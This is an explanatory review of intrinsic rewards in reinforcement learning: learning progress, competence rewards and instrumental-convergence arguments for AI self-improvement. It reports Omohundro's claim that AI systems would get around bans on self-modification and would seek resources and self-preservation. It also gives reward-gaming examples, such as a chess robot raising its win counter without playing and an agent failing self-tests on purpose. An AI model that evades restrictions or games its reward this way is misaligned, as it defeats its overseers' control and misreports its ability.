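# Rewarding artificial agents for getting better: learning progress, goal mastery and the drive to self-improve

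## Rewards for getting better and the drive to improve oneself

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The rewards usually come from a task a person has chosen, such as winning at chess or stacking blocks. Some researchers instead reward the program for getting better, either for reaching goals it sets itself or for how fast its skill is rising. There is also a theoretical argument, not based on experiments, that almost any sufficiently capable agent would try to improve itself, whatever its goal, because ability helps with most goals. If so, rewards for getting better may be unnecessary.

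Both ideas suggest that agents will keep improving, but for different reasons. An agent rewarded for practising should practise whether or not it helps with anything else, while an agent that practises only because it has worked out that practice helps should stop once it no longer does.

### States, actions and rewards

The learner in reinforcement learning is called an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a chess position or the readings from a robot's joints. It takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and the next state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

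Later rewards normally count for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, defines the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is a reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 20 steps at 0.95.

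The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent benefits from improving itself. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever, but could instead practise for ten steps, earning nothing, and then earn 1.2 per step. With γ = 0.99, practising raises its return from 100 to about 108.5. With γ = 0.95, practising lowers its return from 20 to about 14.4, so the agent does better to carry on as it is. Practice itself earns no reward in this example, and any benefit comes from higher rewards on the ordinary task.

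A policy can also take a goal as an input, which makes it a goal-conditioned policy. One policy can then be used for a range of goals, called the goal space. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. A person, a separate program or the agent itself chooses the next goal.

### Rewards that come from the agent's own learning

Task rewards are often rare. A robot that gets a reward only for opening a locked box may never stumble on the right sequence of movements, and so never learn anything. One response is to add an intrinsic reward, which is a reward computed from the agent's own learning or behaviour and not from success at a task someone else set. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the useful restriction that the calculation may draw only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access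 to hidden facts about the environment. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of combining the two:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

Researchers commonly divide intrinsic rewards into two families, following a typology by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. Knowledge-based rewards, as summarized in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, concern how well the agent can model its surroundings. An agent might earn them for encountering something it failed to predict, or for making its predictions more accurate. Competence-based rewards concern what the agent can do. An agent can have the knowledge without the competence. For example, a robot may correctly predict that a ball will roll off the table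 and still be unable to catch it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that set, pursue and master their own goals.

In either family, the reward can track a level or a change. Learning progress is the change in competence or prediction accuracy over a recent period. It is roughly zero for both hopeless tasks and fully mastered ones, so rewarding it steers the agent towards things it can currently learn. Computing it takes some extra components. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level design in which a lower level acts and learns while a higher level tracks the learning, computes the reward and selects what to try next.

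The word "competence" is also ambiguous. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) takes four meanings that earlier work had found in the psychology of motivation and matches each to existing algorithms: seeing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at a task, and growing in the strength or range of one's skills. Only the last is about getting better. One of the paper's examples of task performance is RIG, a system that imagines a goal and rewards the agent for being close to it. An agent can keep earning that reward by repeating what it already does well. Below, "competence reward" means an intrinsic reward for achieving self-set goals or for the level of skill reached. It does not include rewards for learning progress, which are named separately.

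### Why a capable agent might improve itself anyway

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk based on the paper, explains the reasoning using a chess-playing robot.

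Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software or hardware. A good chess move helps in one game, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning chess helps in every later game and so gives "better performance forever". A system that ranks actions by their effect on its goal will therefore rank such changes very highly.

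The permanence also makes self-modification risky. If a change subtly altered the robot's goal, it would play badly, by its present standard, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely and clarify their goals before changing anything. The legal scholar Peter Salib has used the same risk to object to the whole argument. Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. A system with no access to its own code might build another program to do the improved computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that.

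Omohundro also argued for the same conclusion from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles. Market competition and natural selection remove only the flaws that some rival is exploiting. A system that can inspect itself has an incentive to remove all its flaws, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

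His later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduces the case for acquiring resources to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then the player should try to get more resources. The argument for self-improvement has the same form, and most of the disagreement is about when more ability helps.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful about this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls these convergent instrumental goals, and his list includes cognitive enhancement, self-preservation and acquiring resources. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its goals.

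But Bostrom did not think this held for every kind of improvement. He rejected the general inference that an agent has strong reason to remove its inconsistencies because they can be exploited. An agent that never bets, or expects to meet no bookmaker who would exploit it, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and avoids the effort of fixing them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. When knowledge and intelligence take up time or storage, an agent might prefer to have less of both. His example was the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He did see a very strong case for enhancement in at least one special situation, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

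In Bostrom's version, then, an agent improves itself until further improvement is no longer worthwhile. That point may be further off than it looks. In a footnote about resources, he considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were really 32, with ever smaller benefits, as long as it gave up nothing by checking. Presumably it could also keep improving any ability that made the checks more reliable. A modest goal does not by itself limit self-improvement, and what the agent must give up to improve may matter more.

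Evidence from human behaviour is mixed. Omohundro cited the self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that if his reasoning held for any intelligent agent, it should hold for people too, yet people seldom try to become more rational. Some deliberately avoid it, and many reject high-powered careers. Bostrom's conditions can explain most of this, since learning takes effort and people can rely on the expertise of others. But these conditions also weaken the theory's predictions, because we have to know whether self-improvement is worthwhile for an agent before we can predict whether the agent will pursue it.

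### A strategy does not need its own drive

Someone who buys a plane ticket to visit their sister wants the ticket because it leads to the visit, so the ticket has instrumental value. If they want the visit for itself, it has terminal value (Bostrom says "final"). If the sister moved in next door, they would still want to visit her but would have no use for the ticket.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses plane tickets to clarify the convergence argument. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and saw that a ticket would get them there, not because they have an inner urge to buy tickets. His article *Instrumental convergence* explains more formally that an agent's utility function (the measure of how good it finds each outcome) can lead it to a strategy even if the function has no separate term for that strategy. Adding such a term could even do harm,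 because a paperclip maker that also valued resources for themselves might hoard metal that it should be bending into clips.

The agent needs some way to find the strategy. It might understand that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. Yudkowsky notes that an agent without this understanding might still learn a similar strategy by reinforcement, if gains in computing power repeatedly led to success and training strengthened the behaviour that came before.

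A competence reward adds a separate term for improvement, which the convergence argument does not need. In Kayal and colleagues' formula, the intrinsic reward has its own weight and is added to the task reward even when the new skill does nothing for the task. Yudkowsky allows that some ways of producing agents do build in drives like this, and gives human curiosity as an example. A pure paperclip maximiser would look for a fact only if it might lead to more paperclips, but natural selection gave people an interest in finding things out whether or not they expect to use what they learn.

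The interference that Yudkowsky describes also occurs in practice. Among other methods, Kayal and colleagues tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Because that reward can conflict with the task's reward, they trained the agent on skills first and on the task afterwards, instead of adding the two rewards together. Even so, in the small grid worlds they used, learning a varied set of skills did not make the agent better at exploring.

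Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for instrumental goals because it suggests a psychological tug, and nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. The word suits a competence reward somewhat better, but it can still mislead. Rewards shape a policy during training, and we cannot tell from the reward formula whether the trained agent cares, in any sense, about getting better.

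### Ability beyond the task

Surplus capability is ability beyond what an agent's assigned tasks need or reward. For example, a robot whose only job is to open one door has surplus capability if it has also learned to open drawers. The drawer skill stops being surplus once the robot is asked to open a drawer. Designers often want surplus capability because later tasks may need it. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes intrinsic reward as a signal that can lead an agent to learn a skill that has no immediate use but may be useful later.

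An agent can end up with surplus capability without doing anything to get it. Lintunen and colleagues point to a 2004 system by Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez, in which the agent adds a new skill to its collection whenever it notices a striking event, such as a light coming on. The collection grows because the program is written that way, and no part of the reward is for making it larger.

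Acting in order to gain ability is different, because the agent has to choose practice over something else it could have done. The agent with the discount factor of 0.99 does this when it gives up ten steps of reward, but its task rewards the ability it gains, so none of that ability is surplus. To show that an agent seeks surplus capability, researchers would have to observe it giving something up for a skill that its tasks do not reward.

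Valuing ability for itself is an even stronger condition. A natural test is to remove every use for the skill and see whether the agent still works to acquire or keep it. The sea squirt clearly fails this test. An agent trained on a competence reward may pass it, but habit could produce the same behaviour for a while, so brief persistence would be weak evidence that the agent values the skill for itself.

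### Four questions to ask of any such system

An agent can be rewarded for succeeding at a goal it set itself, for its level of skill, or for learning progress. Progress can be measured in a signed form, which counts a loss of skill as negative, or an absolute form, which counts any change as positive. An agent rewarded for absolute progress could therefore, in principle, earn reward by getting worse.

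The effect of rewarding progress also depends on which part of the system receives the reward. In the two-level design that Desvaux and colleagues describe, one part measures progress and another acts. A designer can use the measurement to choose the next exercise while rewarding the learner only for the exercise itself. The learner then follows a curriculum built around progress but has no incentive of its own to make progress.

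These rewards also differ in when they run out. In Barto and Singh's system, the reward for turning on the light shrinks towards zero as the agent comes to expect success. A reward for learning progress also stops when there is nothing left to learn, or nothing the agent is able to learn. A reward for success alone, however, can continue indefinitely on goals the agent mastered long ago.

Finally, an agent may earn the reward without really improving. Belikov lists several ways this happens. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. One rewarded for control over its surroundings may repeatedly flip a switch with many settings, and two such agents may send each other arbitrary messages, each collecting reward from the other's predictable replies. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number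 in its win counter and which finds that it can do so without playing. He proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world rather than by the counter. This is harder to do for competence or learning progress, because these are facts about the agent, and the system often calculates them from its own record of successes and failures. Checking whether a rising score reflects real skill requires a test scored by something other than the agent.

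## A simulated learner that plans to improve and one that is paid to

An agent that improves because ability is useful can behave just like one that is rewarded for improving. In *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, the psychologists Xiang and Gershman (2025) simulated both kinds of agent on the same tasks to explain why people try to get better at things. One agent, the planner, earns only task reward. The other plans equally well but also earns a bonus whenever its competence rises, so any difference in behaviour comes from the bonus.

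### Competence as part of the state

In most reinforcement learning, the state describes only the outside world. Xiang and Gershman add the agent's own competence, a number c, to the state and call the result a reflective Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) An agent planning in this setting can take into account both the reward for an action and how skilled it will be afterward.

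At each step the agent chooses a task of difficulty d and an effort level e between 0 and 1. Its chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ce − d)))

The product ce is the agent's output. When output equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. The constant k, which is 2 in the simulations, sets how much a small margin matters: one unit above the difficulty gives an 88% chance of success, and one unit below gives 12%. The reward is

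r = d × P(success) − αe

so harder tasks pay more and effort costs something. With α at 0.2, though, full effort costs only 0.2 per step. Competence then changes by

c′ = c + βe × exp(−(c − d)² / 2σ²)

With β = 2 and σ = 1, full effort on a task at the agent's level adds 2 units of competence, while a task two units easier or harder adds only 0.27. The gain depends on effort and difficulty, so the agent can improve even when it fails. A larger σ would let it learn from a wider range of tasks. Xiang and Gershman suggest that σ is large for running, since even short, slow runs build endurance, and small for mathematics.

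The agents start at competence 10 and plan over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.9. Competence cannot exceed 100. Even at the maximum gain of 2 per step, an agent needs 45 steps to reach that limit, so the simulation is barely long enough.

### Why the planner practises

Suppose an agent at competence 10 works at full effort. On a task of difficulty 8.5, which yields about as much reward as any, it succeeds 95% of the time, receives an average reward of 7.9 after the deduction for effort, and gains 0.65 units of competence. On a task of difficulty 9.5, it succeeds only 73% of the time and receives an average of 6.7, but gains 1.76 units. By choosing the harder task, the agent gives up about 1.2 in immediate reward for an extra 1.1 units of competence.

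Each extra unit lets the agent take on harder tasks, which adds nearly 1 to its reward at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every later step is worth 9 now, so the planner should clearly take the harder task. In doing so, it mostly gives up the reward from succeeding more often, since effort reduces the reward very little.

Xiang and Gershman also tested two agents that each lack part of the planner's reasoning. The short-sighted one has a discount factor of 0, so it always takes the task with the highest expected immediate reward. It still improves somewhat by accident, because that task is close enough to its level to teach it something. These gains shrink as rewards get larger, because the agent has more to lose by failing and leaves itself a wider safety margin. By the model's equations, its gain per step falls from about 0.7 at competence 10 to about 0.15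 at competence 50.

The other cut-down agent cares about the future as much as the planner does, but believes that its competence can never change. It plans with β set to 0, although its real competence still follows the growth equation. It chooses the same task at every step and soon outgrows it, so its competence reaches only about 12 after 50 steps. The planner needs both foresight and a correct belief that practice works.

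Xiang and Gershman compared all these agents with studies that found students learn more when the difficulty of their work matches their ability and keeps up with it. They imitated badly matched teaching by fixing the difficulty at 9, 10 or 11, or by tying it to the progress of a learner who started three units higher or lower. The planner and the paid agent both reproduced the findings, and the other two agents reproduced them only in part. These comparisons therefore give no reason to prefer the planner to the paid agent.

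One of the matches is also weaker than it looks. Xiang and Gershman write that an agent held at difficulty 11 stops learning because the task is too hard. But under their growth equation, an agent at full effort would pass 11 after one step and then stop learning because the task was too easy.

Some separate evidence suggests that people plan for competence in this way. In four experiments with 396 participants, Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2024), in *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration*, asked people whom they would train or recruit for a joint task. A model that weighed the eventual returns against the costs of hiring and training fitted their choices better than one based on how much each collaborator would improve in a single session. But participants were deciding about the skills of simulated collaborators, not their own. Someone might train others for purely practical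 reasons and still enjoy getting better for its own sake.

### A reward that stops rising

To distinguish the learner that plans to improve from the one rewarded for improving, Xiang and Gershman changed the task reward in a simulation meant to match a field experiment on school attendance awards. Success at any task of difficulty 15 or above now earned the same reward of 100, and easier tasks earned nothing. A second version set the threshold at 50.

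With either threshold, the planner improved until it could earn the reward and then stopped. The paid agent kept improving.

The planner has reason to go slightly past the threshold, because at competence 15 it would fail half the time on a task of difficulty 15. At competence 17 it succeeds 98% of the time, so it has little left to gain. More competence would still reduce the effort of doing the same task, but that saves at most 0.2 per step, while the penalty for a failure is 100. The planner stops improving because it has to give something up to improve, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which could keep checking without giving anything up.

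The calculation is different for the agent that is rewarded for improving. At competence 30, it can do a task of difficulty 15 almost perfectly, earning a reward of 100 and learning practically nothing. A task of difficulty 30 earns the same reward only half the time, but raises the agent's competence by 2. In these simulations each unit of competence earns a bonus of about 100, so the harder task brings 50 in expected task reward and about 200 in bonus. The simulation gives both kinds of reward equal weight, so the agent gives up task reward to gain surplus capability.

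The planner's behaviour also depends on how much it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, it still worked towards the easy goal but gave up on the hard one. Getting from competence 10 to 50 takes about 20 steps at best. At a discount factor of 0.5, an endless stream of 100-point rewards starting 20 steps away is worth about 0.0002 now, far less than the penalty for one step of full effort. At 0.9, the same stream is worth about 120. The easy goal is about three steps away, so it is worth pursuing at either discount factor.

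Xiang and Gershman used this result to explain an experiment in which frequent bad news about progress discouraged people and a reminder that the goal was attainable helped. They treated the bad news as a harder goal and the reminder as a higher discount factor. The second choice is questionable, because telling people that a goal is attainable seems more likely to change what they believe practice will achieve than how much they care about the future.

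When reward kept rising with difficulty, as in the original simulations, both agents kept improving, and the one rewarded for improvement became only slightly more competent than the planner. All of the planner's extra ability helped it earn task reward. A ceiling on task reward therefore stops the instrumental drive to improve, but not the drive that comes from rewarding improvement directly. Without a ceiling, it would be hard to tell from an agent's practice alone which drive it had.

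### How large the bonus has to be

The paid agent's reward is

r = w(c′ − c) + (1 − w)(d × P(success) − αe)

where w, set to 0.5, is the weight on improvement. But Xiang and Gershman also multiplied the bonus by the largest reward available from the task, to put the two on a similar scale. Without this step, they report, the paid agent behaved almost exactly like the planner unless w was 1, which removes the task reward altogether.

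In the threshold example, an agent at competence 30 without the rescaling would lose 50 in expected task reward to gain a bonus of 2. It could lose less by choosing a slightly easier task, but it would also learn less. By the model's equations, once the agent is past the threshold, practice increases its total reward only if the bonus per unit of competence gained is more than about 6.6. That bonus is 1 without rescaling and about 100 with it.

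The form of the bonus matters as well as its size. Designers can add a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any score they assign to states, without changing which policy is best. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, build on this result, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Using competence as the score, the bonus for improvement splits into two parts:

c′ − c = (γc′ − c) + (1 − γ)c′

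The first part has the harmless form, so only the second can change what the agent should do. With γ at 0.9, the second part adds 0.1 to the reward per step for each unit of competence the agent has. Where reward rises with difficulty, a unit of competence already yields nearly 1 per step, so the unscaled bonus makes little difference. Rescaling raises the 0.1 to about 10.

So a reward for improvement makes an agent seek surplus capability only if that reward is larger than the task reward the agent gives up by practising.

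Lidayan and colleagues also show how a bonus for improvement can run out. They trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley, which requires first backing up the opposite slope to build momentum. When they rewarded the car's current distance from the lowest point, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. They then based the bonus on the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over time, which cannot keep rising because the valley has a fixed width. With this bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without one.

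They prove more generally that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus eventually stops leading the agent away from good performance on its task. Competence in Xiang and Gershman's simulation also never falls and has an upper limit, so the agent rewarded for improving must eventually stop receiving its bonus, but by then it has acquired all the surplus capability available.

### Other reasons to stop, and reasons to go on

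A planner may stop improving even when its reward has no ceiling. Zhu and Zhao, in *A Rational Model of Growth Mindset Theory*, describe an agent that at each step either practises or uses the skill it has. Practice earns nothing but has some chance m of raising its skill by one level. Using the skill earns R, and each new level adds w to that amount, without limit. If D steps remain, the agent should practise for about

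D/2 − R/(2wm)

steps and then stop for good. With 45 steps left, R at 51, w at 7.5 and m at 0.5, that comes to 16 steps of practice followed by 29 steps of using the skill. Another level would still raise its reward, but too few steps remain to make up for the time spent practising.

Zhu and Zhao's agent has to estimate m from experience. Given a choice between an easy skill and a challenging one, agents that initially estimated m at 0.3 used the easy skill without practising, even when the true value was 0.7. Without practice, they had no evidence that it would have worked. Agents with higher initial estimates corrected them as they went, but earned less overall when the skill really was hard to improve. Xiang and Gershman's planner avoids both mistakes because it has an exact model of how practice will change its competence.

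Even an ideal learner may choose not to learn more. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a newly hatched caterpillar can keep eating the weed it is on or spend energy checking a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being a better source of food. To choose well, the caterpillar has to "plan through its own learning", since it can stay at the bush if it finds food there and otherwise go back to the weed for good. If it discounts the future heavily enough, its best choice is never to check the bush.

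Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to keep improving. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post, discusses satisficers, which are agents that aim only for a good enough outcome. It argues that a satisficer might rewrite itself to pursue the best possible outcome, as a precaution in case it cannot work out all the right strategies in advance. This is a fair objection to relying on a ceiling. The planner in the threshold simulation stops where it does because it knows its competence exactly and knows that the reward will not change. If it were unsure of its skill, or thought the threshold might rise, it would have reason to build up a margin. The size of that margin would depend on what the agent had to give up for the extra practice.

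Xiang and Gershman also assume that skills never fade. If skills did fade, the planner would have to keep practising just to earn the same reward, so continued practice would not show that it was seeking surplus capability. They note that their framework could include fading skills and uncertainty about competence, but have not simulated either.

In all these simulations, the researchers decide which tasks pay. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers an agent that chooses its own goals. If it simply maximized expected reward, he argues, it would keep choosing the nearest goal it could already reach. He proposes that it should instead choose goals by

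U = V − V̂

where V is the return it would really get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is the return it currently expects. Like learning progress, this score is zero for both mastered and hopeless goals, because in each case the agent gets what it expects. It is positive only for goals on which the agent will do better than it expects. As it learns, its expectations catch up, that goal stops being attractive, and it moves on to another.

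The planner stops improving when its tasks no longer reward it, but Gershman's agent would keep improving for as long as it could find goals of this kind. He argues that the agent also could not easily fool itself by treating everything as rewarding, because that would raise its expectations too. His proposal is mathematical so far, and he has not turned it into a practical algorithm or tested how well it would work with a very large goal space.

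## Robots that choose goals by learning progress

Gershman's rule for choosing goals exists only as mathematics, but roboticists have used a related rule since the 2000s. Their robots track how fast they are improving at different activities and spend more time on those where they improve fastest. The idea began as a way for a program to learn about its surroundings efficiently and later became a way to choose which skills to practise.

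### From prediction errors to goals

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded a program whenever it failed to predict what would happen next. Schmidhuber later explained in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that this assumed the program would improve wherever its errors were large, which is not true for random noise.

Schmidhuber's next design, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), rewarded improvement instead. One module predicts what will happen, and another estimates how reliable those predictions are. At each step the program's reward is the change in estimated reliability, positive or negative, and it tries to maximize the discounted sum of these changes. He tested the program in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were predictable and others random. Its errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than those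 of a program that explored at random. The paper also suggested a variant that rewards the absolute size of the expected change in the predictor's output.

Schmidhuber also considered whether such a reward is necessary. He accepted that an ideal reinforcement learner would discover the value of curiosity by itself, to the extent that curiosity helped it earn other rewards, which is close to Omohundro's argument about self-improvement. But this discovery might take an enormous amount of computation, especially when other rewards are rare, so he preferred to build curiosity in. His argument assumes that understanding the world better always helps, and he acknowledged that this might be false.

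Another problem is that a robot that can do several things can seem to make progress just by switching between them. Suppose it tracks a single error rate, and makes many errors when gripping objects but few when following a light with its camera. If it stops gripping and follows the light, its error rate drops, even though it hasn't learned anything. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pointed out that switching activities like this could earn more reward than getting better at one of them.

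The solution was to compare the robot's performance only across similar situations. As the robot gathers experience, the system divides the range of possible situations and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. Progress in a region is the fall in its average error, typically measured by comparing the average over about 25 recent predictions with the same average 15 predictions earlier. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected progress at the next step. On a baby's play mat, a physical robot running this system started with things that were easy to learn and gradually moved on to harder ones, avoiding situations in which it could learn nothing.

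This robot was learning to predict the effects of its actions, which is different from learning to achieve things. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, noted that a robot exploring its own movements might learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would do better to learn to push the ball in ten directions. They had the robot explore goals instead, such as positions for its hand to reach. It repeats a loop:

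1. Sample a goal, favouring parts of the goal space where recent attempts have brought progress.
2. Attempt the goal.
3. Score the attempt.
4. Update the progress estimate for that part of the goal space, and choose again.

Baranes and Oudeyer tested choosing goals by learning progress on a many-jointed arm, a four-legged walker, and an arm controlling a flexible fishing rod. Choosing goals this way was more efficient than choosing them at random. The robots moved on to harder goals over time and learned which goals they could not reach.

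### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) applied the loop to a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. They divided the arm's goals by hand into four groups called modules. In Reach, the arm moves its gripper to a point in space. In Push, it slides a cube to a point on the table. In Pick and Place, it moves a cube to a point that may be in the air, and in Stack, it puts one cube on the other. A single neural network, trained as a goal-conditioned policy, controls the arm in all four modules.

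To track its competence, the arm spends 10% of its episodes testing itself on randomly chosen modules, without the random variation it normally adds to its movements. It records each result as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Competence in a module is the average of the last 300 results, and progress is

LP = C(now) − C(300 self-tests ago)

so the system compares the latest 300 results with the 300 before them. It then chooses module i for practice with probability

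p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP|

where N is the number of modules and the sum covers all of them. With ε at 0.4, the system shares out 40% of the practice equally and the remaining 60% in proportion to absolute progress. Within the chosen module, it picks a target at random.

Suppose the arm has mastered Reach, is quickly learning Push, is starting to forget Pick and Place, and has never managed to stack the cubes. The probabilities might then be:

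| Module | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate | Progress | Chance of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Push | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.55 |
| Pick and Place | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Stack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every module gets 0.4/4 = 0.10 from the equal share. The absolute changes add up to 0.40, so Push gets three quarters of the remaining 0.60, for a total of 0.55, and Pick and Place gets one quarter, for a total of 0.25. If the formula counted only gains, Pick and Place would get 0.10, and the arm would practise it less than half as often even though it was losing the skill.

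A drawback of using the absolute value is that random variation also counts as progress. If the arm's success rate in a module is stuck at 50%, two sets of 300 results will differ by about 0.03 on average through chance alone. Since the rule divides by total progress, even a tiny change can lead to a lot of practice. If the other three modules showed no change, the stuck module would get 70% of the practice. The rule also never stops the arm from practising; it only determines how practice is shared among the modules.

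The arm also stores its past experience and learns from it again later, and the same progress-based probabilities determine how much of this learning goes to each module. An attempt to reach a point can therefore also teach the arm about pushing, if it happened to move the cube. The network's reward is 0 when the arm meets the goal and −1 when it does not, so the network never receives a reward for making progress.

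### What the robot arm learned

Colas and colleagues measured success with separate tests that they set themselves and the arm could not learn from, so the results do not depend on the arm's own record of its progress. In each of five runs, the arm learned Reach first and Push second. It learned the other two modules in either order, or together, depending on where it happened to have its first few successes.

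To test whether choosing modules by learning progress helped, the researchers compared CURIOUS with an otherwise identical system that chose modules at random. They also added up to seven impossible modules, which involved pushing cubes that moved randomly and were out of the arm's reach. With seven of these and four learnable modules, the random system spends 64% of its practice on impossible goals. By the formula above, CURIOUS should spend about 25% on them if it makes no progress on them. As expected, its advantage in learning the four possible modules grew with the number of impossible ones.

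The evidence on forgetting comes from two experiments. In one run, the arm's success at Pick and Place dropped after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because training on other modules had overwritten what it had learned. The drop raised the absolute value of learning progress on that module, so the system went back to practicing it. This shows the mechanism working, but a single run isn't enough to measure how much it helped.

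The other experiment was a controlled comparison of CURIOUS with random selection. After 237,500 episodes, Colas and colleagues shifted the position at which the arm perceived the second cube by as much as the error they allowed when judging whether a push had succeeded. Only one of the four modules used that cube, and average success fell by about a quarter. CURIOUS took 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, while random selection took 78,000. The arm was adapting to a faulty sensor rather than relearning a forgotten skill, but the system responds to any fall in success in the same way.

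These gains depend on how the system measures progress. Colas and colleagues mention earlier work by Vivek Veeriah, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh, who estimated progress from errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. Choosing goals by that measure did no better than choosing them at random. Success rates measure progress more directly, but they respond slowly. Because CURIOUS averages over many results, it continues to practise modules for a while after mastering them and can be late to detect that a new one has become learnable.

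### Rewarding skill and rewarding improvement

CURIOUS uses progress only to choose what to practise. An agent could instead receive its progress as a reward and plan ahead to get as much of it as possible. If progress is measured accurately and losses of skill count as negative progress, the best behaviour for this agent is the same as for one rewarded for how skilled it is.

Let cₜ be the agent's competence at step t, measured across all its goals. The signed progress at that step is cₜ₊₁ − cₜ. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the total is just final competence minus initial competence. With a discount factor γ, the total is

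Σγᵗ(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) = Σγᵗcₜ₊₁ − Σγᵗcₜ

where the sums start at t = 0 and go on forever. The last sum consists of c₀ followed by γ times the sum before it. Substituting this in gives

Σγᵗ(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) = −c₀ + (1 − γ)Σγᵗcₜ₊₁

The agent cannot change its initial competence, c₀. The rest is a reward of 1 − γ per step for each unit of competence the agent has. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent goes from competence 10 to 15 in one step and then stays there. Rewarding its progress gives it 5 once. Rewarding its competence at 0.1 per unit gives it 1.5 per step, which adds up to 15 after discounting, and subtracting the initial 10 also leaves 5.

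An agent rewarded for signed progress stops receiving reward when it stops improving, but it still has a reason to keep its skills, because losing them would reduce its reward.

The two equivalent rewards might still produce different behaviour in practice, because the equivalence applies to the best possible policy and training often produces a worse one. A progress reward also arrives as soon as the agent improves, which could make it easier to identify what caused the improvement.

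Xiang and Gershman's bonus for improvement splits into the same two parts at each step. The harmless part, γcₜ₊₁ − cₜ, is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Its discounted sum is −c₀, whatever the agent does.

The other part, which rewards the agent for being competent, can be a weak incentive. If the agent immediately makes a permanent gain of one unit of competence, that gain is worth 1 in total, whatever the value of γ. But a task reward of 1 per step is worth 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A progress reward of a given size therefore has less influence on an agent that gives more weight to future rewards, at least when ordinary tasks keep providing rewards.

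The identity does not hold for absolute progress, because losses no longer cancel gains. If an agent's competence falls from 15 to 12 and then returns to 15, its signed progress adds up to 0, but its absolute progress adds up to 6, which is more than the 5 it earned for first improving from 10 to 15. The agent could also repeat this cycle. With γ at 0.9, alternating between 15 and 12 at every step would earn a discounted total of 30, so forgetting and relearning would earn much more reward than keeping the skill. If the reward came from self-tests, the agent might not have to forget anything, because it could fail some of the tests on purpose.

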